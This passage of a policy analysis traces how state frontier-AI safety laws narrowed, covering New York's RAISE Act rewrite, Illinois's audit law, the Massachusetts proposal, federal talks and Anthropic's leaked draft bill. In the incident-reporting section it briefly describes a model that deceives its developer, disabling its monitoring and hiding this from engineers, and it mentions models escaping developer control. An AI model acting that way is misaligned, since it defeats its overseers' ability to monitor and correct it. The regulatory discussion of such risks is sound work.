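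According to Mowshowitz, Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had fought SB 1047, circulated a memo against the RAISE Act before the vote and reportedly called legislators. The memo shows that the firm opposed the bill, but not that the firm caused any of these cuts. The bill that passed still had a deployment prohibition and some of the largest fines of any version of these laws.

### The governor's draft

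On December 9, with 11 days left to decide, Hochul sent back the bill with its entire text crossed out and proposed replacing it with SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky reported this first, in Transformer, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* followed. Both relied on unnamed people who had read the draft. Lapowsky's sources clearly disliked it, but the law that followed matches most of what they described.

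One of these sources summed up Hochul's position as "Take it or leave it." MultiState reported that she had threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused. They bargained for about ten days and won some changes. Bores and Gounardes introduced the resulting text in January 2026 as A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate.

| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Governor's draft, December 2025 | Amending act, 2026 |
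|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Every year | None | None | None |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same as the draft |
| Smaller models distilled from frontier models | Covered | Covered if they cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
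| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5 percent of computing costs | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | 15 percent of computing costs | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

### What the rewrite removed

Under the June bill, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState described the ban as applying to models that the developer itself judged too risky, but the text contains no such limit, so a court could have disagreed with the developer's judgment. The bill also defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except to develop or test it, so a company could have broken the law by running a dangerous model internally.

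The chapter amendments removed two related duties along with the ban. One required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release. The other required a safety framework to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if they worked. Mowshowitz pointed out that these rules would have let the attorney general act against a badly inadequate plan before anyone was hurt.

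Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. Under the June bill, releasing the model would almost certainly have been illegal, and the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to $10 million and asked a court to block the release. The amending act, published by the New York State Assembly, lets the company release the model if its framework doesn't rule out release and it publishes a summary of the test results. The act doesn't mention court orders to block a release.

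The state also lost some access to information. The June bill let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a company's framework on request, with almost no redactions, and required companies to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The amending act requires companies only to keep the redacted material for five years.

Moving the threshold from training cost to revenue exempts companies that have raised a lot of money but earned little. A startup that spends $1 billion of investors' money training a frontier model and has $50 million in revenue would have been subject to every duty in the June bill. Under the amending act, it doesn't need a safety framework. It must still publish a short report on each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it couldn't be fined under the act for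 breaking these rules, because the fines apply only to large frontier developers.

The change also widened the law slightly. The June bill covered a model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million, and the amending act has no such test. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations for less than $100 million, and the lighter duties will apply to them.

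The provision on distilled models covered smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. Lapowsky reported that legislators had included it to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources said of its removal, "They just let China off the hook." That claim is doubtful because the June text applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, including distilled ones. A company that spent only $10 million distilling one good model would have been exempt. The provision would mainly have covered distilled models from companies that were already large developers.

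The amending act also postponed the law. The June bill was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after signing, and the new start date is January 1, 2027. In January, Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, had said that if legislators hadn't finished the amendments by March 19, it would mean "not doing our jobs correctly." According to AI Law Wiki, the Assembly passed the amending act on March 11, but the legislature didn't deliver it to Hochul until March 20. She signed it on March 27 (Pozza, Scott and White 2026). The June bill, with its ban on dangerous AI models, therefore seems to have been formally in effect for eight days.

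### What legislators kept or won

The most concrete gain was faster reporting of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report one in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an investigation. Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that there had been "strong efforts" to get the 15-day limit into the New York law.

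City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) explained that legislators also strengthened two phrases about safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company could say it approaches cybersecurity by taking it seriously, but to describe in detail how it handles cybersecurity, it would have to name actual measures. New York's wording partly restores a requirement for "specific detail" that California cut from its bill in the last weeks of its session.

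The institutional gains may matter more in the long run. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates cybersecurity at financial companies. The office can make rules to implement the law and can consider requiring companies to publish or report more than the act does, for instance by sending it their safety frameworks. California's legislators had removed their attorney general's much narrower power to update one definition. New York's office could make disclosure requirements much stricter, though the act does not appear to let it restore the deployment prohibition.

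Large developers will fund the office in proportional shares. They must also file a statement every two years naming their major owners and contacts. A company that hasn't filed and paid may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file. This is the only condition on releasing a model that requires developers to give the state something first, and it doesn't depend on the model's safety.

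Some improvements came from California's text. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Companies must now publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, neither of which the June bill required.

The amending act copied most of the requirements for developers in California's SB 53, but not its whistleblower rules. MultiState noted that most of the major developers are in California, where those rules already apply. However, the California rules don't help these developers' employees in New York offices.

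### Does anyone have to report before harm?

Lapowsky reported that the governor's draft would require companies to disclose incidents only after harm occurred. The San Francisco Public Press said the same of the amending act, but described an exception for events that pose a catastrophic risk. The sponsors instead stressed that companies must report whenever they reasonably believe an incident has happened.

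New York defines the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California, three of which require harm. The other occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The claim that companies must report only after harm is mostly right, but there is an exception. If a model used inside a company disables its monitoring and hides this from the engineers, the company may have to report it within 72 hours, even if nobody has been hurt. But if an engineer switches off the same monitoring by mistake, the company doesn't have to report it, however dangerous the result. The exception is narrower than the San Francisco Public Press suggested, because a high risk of catastrophe isn't enough without deception.

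The reasonable-belief rule lets the 72 hours start before a company is certain that an incident has happened, but three of the four kinds of incident still require that someone has suffered harm. New York, like California, therefore doesn't require a company to report stolen weights until someone is hurt.

The June bill was much broader, covering theft of weights, unauthorized use of a model, a serious failure of safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request, but only if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. That condition would have excluded trivial cases, the main worry about broad reporting rules in California.

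The San Francisco Public Press called the June rule on stolen weights "unconditional," overlooking this condition. It also wrote that Gounardes had drafted the rule after seeing a flaw in California's. But the RAISE Act passed in June, before California's rule had that flaw. In September, California's legislators limited their rule to thefts that cause death or injury, and New York later copied that limit.

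### How much of the law is a copy

The San Francisco Public Press reported that "industry-friendly provisions transplanted into New York's law" match California's text by about 95 percent, but it didn't explain how it measured this. The figure applies only to those provisions and is too high for the two laws as a whole.

The amended RAISE Act plausibly follows SB 53 in its central provisions. According to Cooley, New York copied SB 53's requirements for safety frameworks and its definition of catastrophic risk, and took its definition of a frontier model nearly verbatim. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks and model reports that the two laws require as "identical," which is slightly too strong because New York's wording is firmer.

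But roughly the last quarter of New York's new text deals mainly with matters that SB 53 handles differently or not at all, such as ownership statements, fees, rulemaking and an exemption for universities. Some of it comes from the June bill, including the rule that the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in New York. New York also left out SB 53's whistleblower rules. The 95 percent figure for the copied passages is less striking than it sounds, because copied text naturally matches its source.

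The newspaper also called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. That is fair for what companies must publish when they release a model, but less so for incident reports, because New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's. The new office could widen the gap between the laws by making rules.

### The campaign between passage and signature

Opponents of the RAISE Act had six months to persuade Hochul. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. The San Francisco Public Press, citing other outlets, reported that the group spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. Gounardes mocked the group's text messages to New Yorkers, which warned that the bill would destroy jobs.

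Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and it had more than $100 million. While Bores was running for Congress, the group attacked him over the RAISE Act in an advertisement, saying the bill would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." The election was months away, so Lapowsky suggested the advertisement might also have been meant for Hochul.

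Hochul was raising money for her 2026 reelection. According to New York Times reporting cited by the San Francisco Public Press, she traveled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Ron Conway, an investor and major backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, president of the New York technology industry group Tech:NYC. The bill's supporters also raised money for her. On October 3, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations "have no impact on government decisions."

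There is no proof that any of this spending affected the text. One person who had read Hochul's draft told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," but a gut reaction is weak evidence. The advertisement against Bores started the same week Hochul sent back the bill, probably too late to explain a complete rewrite, though she could have feared such advertisements earlier. Donors on both sides were also giving to her.

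The evidence about the negotiations is better. Before Hochul released her draft, AI companies urged her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. After she signed, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology and AI lobbyists "were able to negotiate changes" that brought it closer. Gounardes, who took part in the talks, said venture capitalists had put "a lot of pressure" on the sponsors and Hochul's office had insisted on following California. The sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view," he told the San Francisco Public Press.

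Companies asked for something close to California's law, the governor demanded it, and the sponsors accepted most of it to get her signature. It seems very likely that lobbying influenced the result, but the record doesn't show that Hochul made the demand because companies had asked. Her draft also went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, according to Lapowsky's sources. The group had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and Hochul's draft ignored those preferences. An official who was only passing on the local industry's requests would presumably have kept that wording.

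Copying a whole law is also easier than negotiating one clause by clause, especially days before a deadline. That could have motivated Hochul's staff, in addition to any wish to please the companies.

### Hochul's reasons

Hochul's first reason was clarity. She said in her approval memo that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The AI Alliance Association, whose members include IBM and Meta, had made much the same complaint to legislative leaders. It said the bill added "layers of busy work" without clear standards for compliance, according to Andrews in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

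The complaint had some merit. The June bill relied on words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable," and a company couldn't be sure in advance how a court would interpret them. The amending act instead lists ten subjects that every framework must cover, which is easier to check. But it is clearer partly because it requires less. A company must address each subject but can decide for itself how safe to be. Legislators could have kept the duty to have appropriate safeguards and added the list to explain it. Vagueness also doesn't justify cutting fines by 90 percent or replacing a spending test with a revenue test, since a company can calculate either figure.

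The memo called the changes "certain clarifications." It described them as adding requirements to publish safety frameworks with standardized criteria and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The June bill already required publication and 72-hour reports, so only the standardized criteria and the definition of an incident were new. The passages that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes at length don't mention the deployment prohibition.

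Her second reason was uniformity. She said in a press release that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Lobbyists had argued that similar laws would give companies certainty. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy."

There is a good case for matching California's law. Two laws that define the same incident differently force companies to run two reporting systems, which costs money without making anyone safer. Shared definitions also let officials compare reports from different states. Hochul had a political reason to stay close to California as well. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that there shouldn't be "50 discordant" sets of rules. Nearly identical laws in two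 large states are harder to cite as an example of discord.

But uniformity is a better reason for shared definitions and forms than for any particular level of safety. A developer can comply with both states' rules by following the stricter one. Kilpatrick expected this with incident reports, advising that companies might design their procedures around New York's 72-hour deadline. Developers could also have followed the deployment prohibition without violating SB 53, because nothing in SB 53 requires a company to release a dangerous model.

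Copying SB 53 would also have added little protection. Lapowsky compared the copying to the technology industry's promotion of similar privacy laws across the country. A weak privacy law at least gives a state's residents rights they wouldn't otherwise have. But California's law already required the large AI developers to publish their frameworks and model reports, which anyone in New York could read. A copy would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One source told Lapowsky there was little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. That was an exaggeration even for the draft, because a second enforcer would be useful if California was reluctant to enforce its law or repealed it. But the small difference explains why the sponsors cared so much about going beyond SB 53.

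The order of events also weakens the argument from uniformity. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, California had no law to match. SB 53 became the standard only after legislators cut it in September, under pressure from its opponents and with Newsom's administration involved. By December, Hochul could present those cuts as the two states' common position, although New York's legislature had voted for something stronger. The edits to California's incident rules therefore took effect in New York too, without the companies having to win the same argument again.

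### The sponsors' verdicts

The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory. Bores said they had "defeated last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill" and shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety." Gounardes told City & State New York they had passed "the strongest law in the country." Their joint press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), said the law "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations." That is an increase on California's $1 million, but the bill they had passed in June allowed $30 million.

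Whether New York's law is stronger than California's depends on what one values. New York requires faster reporting and more detailed frameworks, sets higher fines for repeat violations, and gives a regulator the power to make rules. California has special whistleblower protections, and its law took effect a year earlier. New York's sponsors lost nearly every rule in the June bill about how safe a model had to be, but kept most of its disclosure rules.

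Gounardes was more guarded in January 2026. He told the San Francisco Public Press that he was "happy where we ended" but didn't regard the matter as closed, and that he and his colleagues might come back to fix what Hochul's office had refused to accept.

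## After enactment: how the narrower laws work and which duties came back

In May 2026, a little over four months after SB 53 took effect, Illinois legislators announced their own version of it. They added an annual third-party audit, which California had deleted. Two days later Gounardes introduced a bill to add one in New York, and in July the Massachusetts Senate voted for something more demanding than either. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing dangerous models have not come back in any state. Similar ideas resurfaced in Congress, in talks on a bill that would also override state AI laws.

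### What SB 53 has produced

California can penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the law's effect depends on what developers commit to in their frameworks. In July 2026, several AI companies' frameworks still contained commitments too vague to audit, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. One example is "we may also solicit external expert input," which no company could break. The paper doesn't name the companies or count the vague commitments, so it doesn't show how common they are. The September 2025 edits had removed two rules aimed at vague commitments, one requiring "specific detail" and one requiring auditors to list passages too vague to check.

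Companies have been more forthcoming about what their models can do. Scott Wisor, policy director of the nonprofit Secure AI, told Illinois senators that three leading companies had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon (Capitol News Illinois, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Supporters of SB 53 had hoped legislators would use companies' disclosures this way, as grounds for further rules. But SB 53 is only partly responsible for these disclosures, because leading developers were publishing safety evaluations before it required them to.

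Anthropic had also said that its model Mythos was too powerful to release to the public. No state law required Anthropic to hold it back. SB 53 would have allowed a release if the company's framework permitted one and the company published a summary of its risk assessments.

The law's other effects are harder to see from outside. Companies send their incident reports and summaries of risks from internal models to the Office of Emergency Services. Both are exempt from public records requests, and the office's first anonymized report on incidents isn't due until 2027. Without auditors, it is also hard to catch a company violating its own framework.

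### Illinois adds an auditor

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (some law firms give July 7). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 covers the same models and developers as California's SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. Its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and its maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, match New York's. It also requires audits, and neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

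From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses the $500 million revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to find one. The auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, but doesn't judge whether the company's framework would keep anyone safe. Because the act requires each company to follow its own framework, much of the auditor's work is comparing what the company promised with what it did.

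The company has to show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. To protect its secrets, it can make auditors read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The auditor's report must describe each material deviation from the act and the company's explanation for it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have any real power. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

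The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy. SB 1047 was stricter on this point because it would have given California's attorney general the full report on request.

The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it can choose a different one the next year.

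Suppose the company in the earlier example skips its promised check by outside biologists in March 2028, and the auditor reports in December. The report would list the skipped check as a deviation, and the public would learn of it by January 2029 unless the company could justify redacting it. The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. The audit makes it much more likely that someone finds the breach, but it comes too late to affect the release. If the framework had said only that the company "may" consult biologists, the auditor would have no deviation to report.

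Illinois copied California's text, including several of the cuts California made in September 2025. Developers don't have to report stolen model weights until someone is hurt, and the whistleblower rules leave out contractors. Legislators could have used stronger versions of both provisions from SB 53's July 2025 text, or the stronger rule on stolen weights from the RAISE Act as New York first passed it.

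Legislators amended the bill further during its short passage through the Senate. They moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028, added requirements for frameworks, set rules for who could act as an auditor, and required developers to register with the state and pay fees. They also clarified that the act creates no civil liability, which presumably means that it gives victims no new right to sue, not that it cancels any existing right. Capitol News Illinois reported that the amendments drew on requests and recommendations from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but didn't report who had asked for which change. As in California, the edits are public, but most can't be traced to whoever requested them.

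### Who wanted the audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for Illinois's SB 315. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits, though it could have objected to many other parts of that bill. In Illinois, OpenAI said it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. It may have thought that having similar rules in three large states was worth a yearly audit of whether it kept its own promises.

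The trade groups didn't follow the two companies. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. TechNet and Jeremy Kudon, who runs the American Innovators Network, raised concerns about the audits. Kudon's group had campaigned against the RAISE Act.

Kudon called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. The audit rule applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which can afford a lawyer. Kudon argued that $500 million will stop being a lot of money as the AI business grows, but even if he is right about the growth, a company with that much revenue could still afford a lawyer. He made a better point about companies that build on someone else's open-source model. The act counts the computing power used for the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, so a small company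 that modifies a very large model could become a frontier developer. It would then owe the state incident reports and a short report on its model, but not an audit.

Kudon also complained that the audits violated a principle the industry had set out from the beginning, that "we would have three states all following the same framework." On this view, SB 53 was supposed to be the standard, and Illinois undermined it by adding audits.

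### Is anyone ready to audit an AI company?

The trade groups argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, no established methods and no accepted safety standards to audit against. Ninia Linero of TechNet told senators that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that the bill as first drafted would let his next-door neighbor do the audits, according to Capitol News Illinois.

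Curran was right about that draft, and the amendments partly fixed the problem. An auditor now needs "demonstrated competence," including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. This rules out people with no relevant experience, but Illinois doesn't license these auditors. The statute requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," though the field has hardly any yet. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers often lack auditing experience or the independence the act requires.

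The NYU Stern Center called the trade groups' argument weak because auditors have until 2028 to prepare and are more likely to do so if a law guarantees them customers. The committee staff who added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 had made the same argument, but they allowed more than four years, compared with about 18 months in Illinois.

The center's second reason is that the audit is modest. Experts disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, but an auditor can check whether a company ran a test it had promised to run without settling that question. This answers most of Linero's objection. Auditors still have to judge some things, such as which deviations are "material," but financial auditors make judgments of that kind all the time.

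Because the Illinois audit is so modest, however, a company with a poor framework can get a clean report every year, and readers might take the report as evidence that its models are safe. The center recognizes this problem and wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework. That would bring back the difficulty about safety standards that the Illinois audit avoids.

Another old objection, that outside evaluators had struggled to get access to companies at all, has weakened. In an essay in the fall of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Anthropic had begun working with some by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These evaluators aren't doing the Illinois audit, but a company that can accommodate them should be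 able to give an auditor access too.

### Gounardes tries again in New York

Gounardes suggested in January that he might try again to get what Hochul's office had refused, and he did so on May 15. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add yearly outside verification to the RAISE Act. Legislators had cut a similar requirement from the act before passing it in 2025.

The verifier would check whether a company had followed its framework, as in Illinois. It would also identify where the framework needs "additional clarity and detail" before anyone can properly assess compliance, which directly addresses promises about what a company "may" do. It would check whether the company had blacked out more than the law allows, and whether the company's statements to the public and to officials about catastrophic risk were consistent with the verifier's findings. If an executive told a legislative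 hearing that outside biologists test every model, and the verifier found that they had tested one in three, the verifier would have to report the discrepancy.

S. 10373 would also give the company less control over the results. The verifier, rather than the company, would publish the summary, and the attorney general and the state's new AI office could inspect the full report.

The bill addresses the shortage of auditors by phasing in accreditation. Verification would start about a month after the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and for the first two years a company could use any verifier without a financial stake in it. During that time the AI office would write rules for accrediting verifiers, and from 2029 only accredited ones could do the work. The office could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at AI companies for a period afterwards, and it would have to review its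 rules every year as the market and the science changed. The early reports might well be uneven, but they would give the office some experience to draw on for its rules.

The Senate assigned the bill to its Committee on Internet and Technology. It had not become law by mid-July, when Latham & Watkins listed New York among the states that don't require audits. Hochul would have to sign the bill for it to become law. Her own draft of the RAISE Act did not require audits, and she could again demand chapter amendments.

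### Massachusetts and the question of adequacy

Illinois auditors check whether a company has kept its promises, while the Massachusetts Senate voted to have outsiders assess the models themselves. Independent evaluators would examine each leading company's frontier models at least once every 120 days for the potential to cause a catastrophe, regardless of what the company's own framework said. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the findings would be public but that the state couldn't use them to halt development. Companies would also undergo an annual compliance review like the one in Illinois.

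This is closer than any enacted law to the outside testing that Newsom's working group had recommended in 2025.

The Massachusetts proposal also split the two companies that had supported Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

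Fowler's comparison is fair about the workload, but a check of the wipers might not reassure someone worried about the engine. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Evaluators could take up a lot of staff time, but since the state couldn't use their findings to stop anything, a delay would be largely the company's decision. Finally, OpenAI wanted states to adopt the Illinois law as a common standard, arguing that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion."

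The proposal's prospects are uncertain because only the Senate has passed it. Senators attached it to a $575 million economic development bill that they passed on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version 148 to 2 with no rules on frontier AI. Six legislators have been trying to reconcile the two texts in a conference committee since July 30. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they were still stuck on December 3.

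Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the committee's six members. The committee has to finish before the session ends on January 5, and unfinished bills don't carry over. Governor Maura Healey, who left AI safeguards out of her original proposal, must also agree. The provisions could be dropped in a trade over housing or tax rebates without anyone having to vote against them.

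### Congress

Federal negotiators went back to tools that the states had dropped. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws.

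In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised her own concerns. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted "a rocky road ahead." By November 30 federal AI legislation had "largely stalled," according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

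In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept overriding state laws before he persuaded Trahan. The act would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would also require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk, and would set standards for those evaluators.

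### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company was proposing the original wording of a law, an earlier stage than any of the edits to the state bills.

Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and only by persuading a federal court. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The casualty and damage thresholds match California's, but California uses them to decide what companies must disclose, while the draft used them to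 limit when the government could act.

The draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and third-party evaluation, and so would have displaced the Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic praised over the summer. Anthropic had supported state rules in the absence of a federal standard, so the two positions don't quite contradict each other, but the federal standard it offered was weaker in some respects. Evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and certified their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

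Most of the anger was about the blocking power. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of a blocking order to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who explained SB 1047's amendments for its sponsors in 2024 and is now general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He noted that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

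There is a case for involving a judge. Hashim, who was very critical of the draft, described Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch," and LawAI considers it a serious problem that the government can act against an AI company without due process. But a hearing before a neutral judge would have solved that problem without instructions to weigh only one side's losses or a ban on the states acting instead.

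The 2026 draft resembles Anthropic's position on SB 1047. In 2024 the company wanted to limit state action before any harm to a few cases, including an imminent catastrophe. The draft's blocking power has about the same threshold, although the company itself said the risks had grown since then. Hashim did say the draft's rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

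Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded that the draft put the company's published policy ideas into legal language because congressional offices had wanted to see it. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted in law, and that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it wants, so they will treat the text as a starting point for bargaining.

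On November 30, Amodei published a more demanding outline, but it was an essay, not bill text that legislators could amend. It proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the development of frontier AI. On December 7 he addressed the leaked draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He acknowledged mistakes and said that his team had gone beyond its intended task and that he hadn't read the text himself. His account may well be true, but the congressional offices that received the draft had no way of knowing this.

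### Ceiling, floor or base

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table shows how the three current laws treat the main duties from earlier bills.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual third-party audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
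| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report stolen weights before anyone is hurt | No | No | No |
| Special whistleblower protection for contractors | No | No | No |
| Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | No | No | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | No | No |
| Be able to shut a model down | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

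SB 53 has worked best as a base for later laws. A legislature that starts from it inherits definitions that companies already know and can focus on one or two additions. Both later laws exceed SB 53, but New York left out its whistleblower rules, so it has been neither a general ceiling nor a strict floor. Latham & Watkins told its clients that the Illinois law would require no significant new spending for more than a year, so it is hard to describe this kind of copy as a threat to the industry.

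So far, though, states have added only ways of finding out what companies do. An audit, a shorter deadline and a registration form help a state learn whether a company has kept its word, but they don't set how safe a model has to be. No state has gone further than California on that subject. New York's bill originally banned dangerous releases, but the state cut it back to California's level, and Illinois made a point of clarifying that it was creating no liability. Even the Massachusetts proposal, which would have outsiders judge how dangerous a model is, wouldn't let the state act on their findings.

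The industry's idea of an acceptable standard has also changed. In May Kudon objected that audits broke the agreed pattern, but by August OpenAI was recommending the Illinois law, including its audits, as the pattern for everyone else. A duty that one state adopts can become part of the standard that companies defend when the next state proposes its own rules.

Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, wondered whether these laws would serve as a "springboard" or whether modest rules would "get locked in as the long-term norm." Congress could settle the question. The Senate negotiators' plan would replace the state laws with a duty of care and a power to block releases, both of which the states gave up. Anthropic's leaked draft would have replaced the state laws with a much narrower blocking power, and it would not have let the Commerce Department set safety standards later. Under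 either plan, states could no longer build on SB 53, and only Congress could pass stronger rules on the subjects it covers.

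## Did pressure or learning drive the narrowing?

California's largest cuts removed the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing dangerous models. They seem to have come mainly from political learning, since Newsom had vetoed one bill and Wiener wrote the next one to avoid a second veto. Industry pressure best explains why SB 53 lost its protection for contractors, and it very probably contributed to New York's rewrite. Policy learning explains several fixes to SB 1047 but few of the later cuts. Some edits are still unexplained because nobody who took part has said who wanted them.

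### Theories of lobbying

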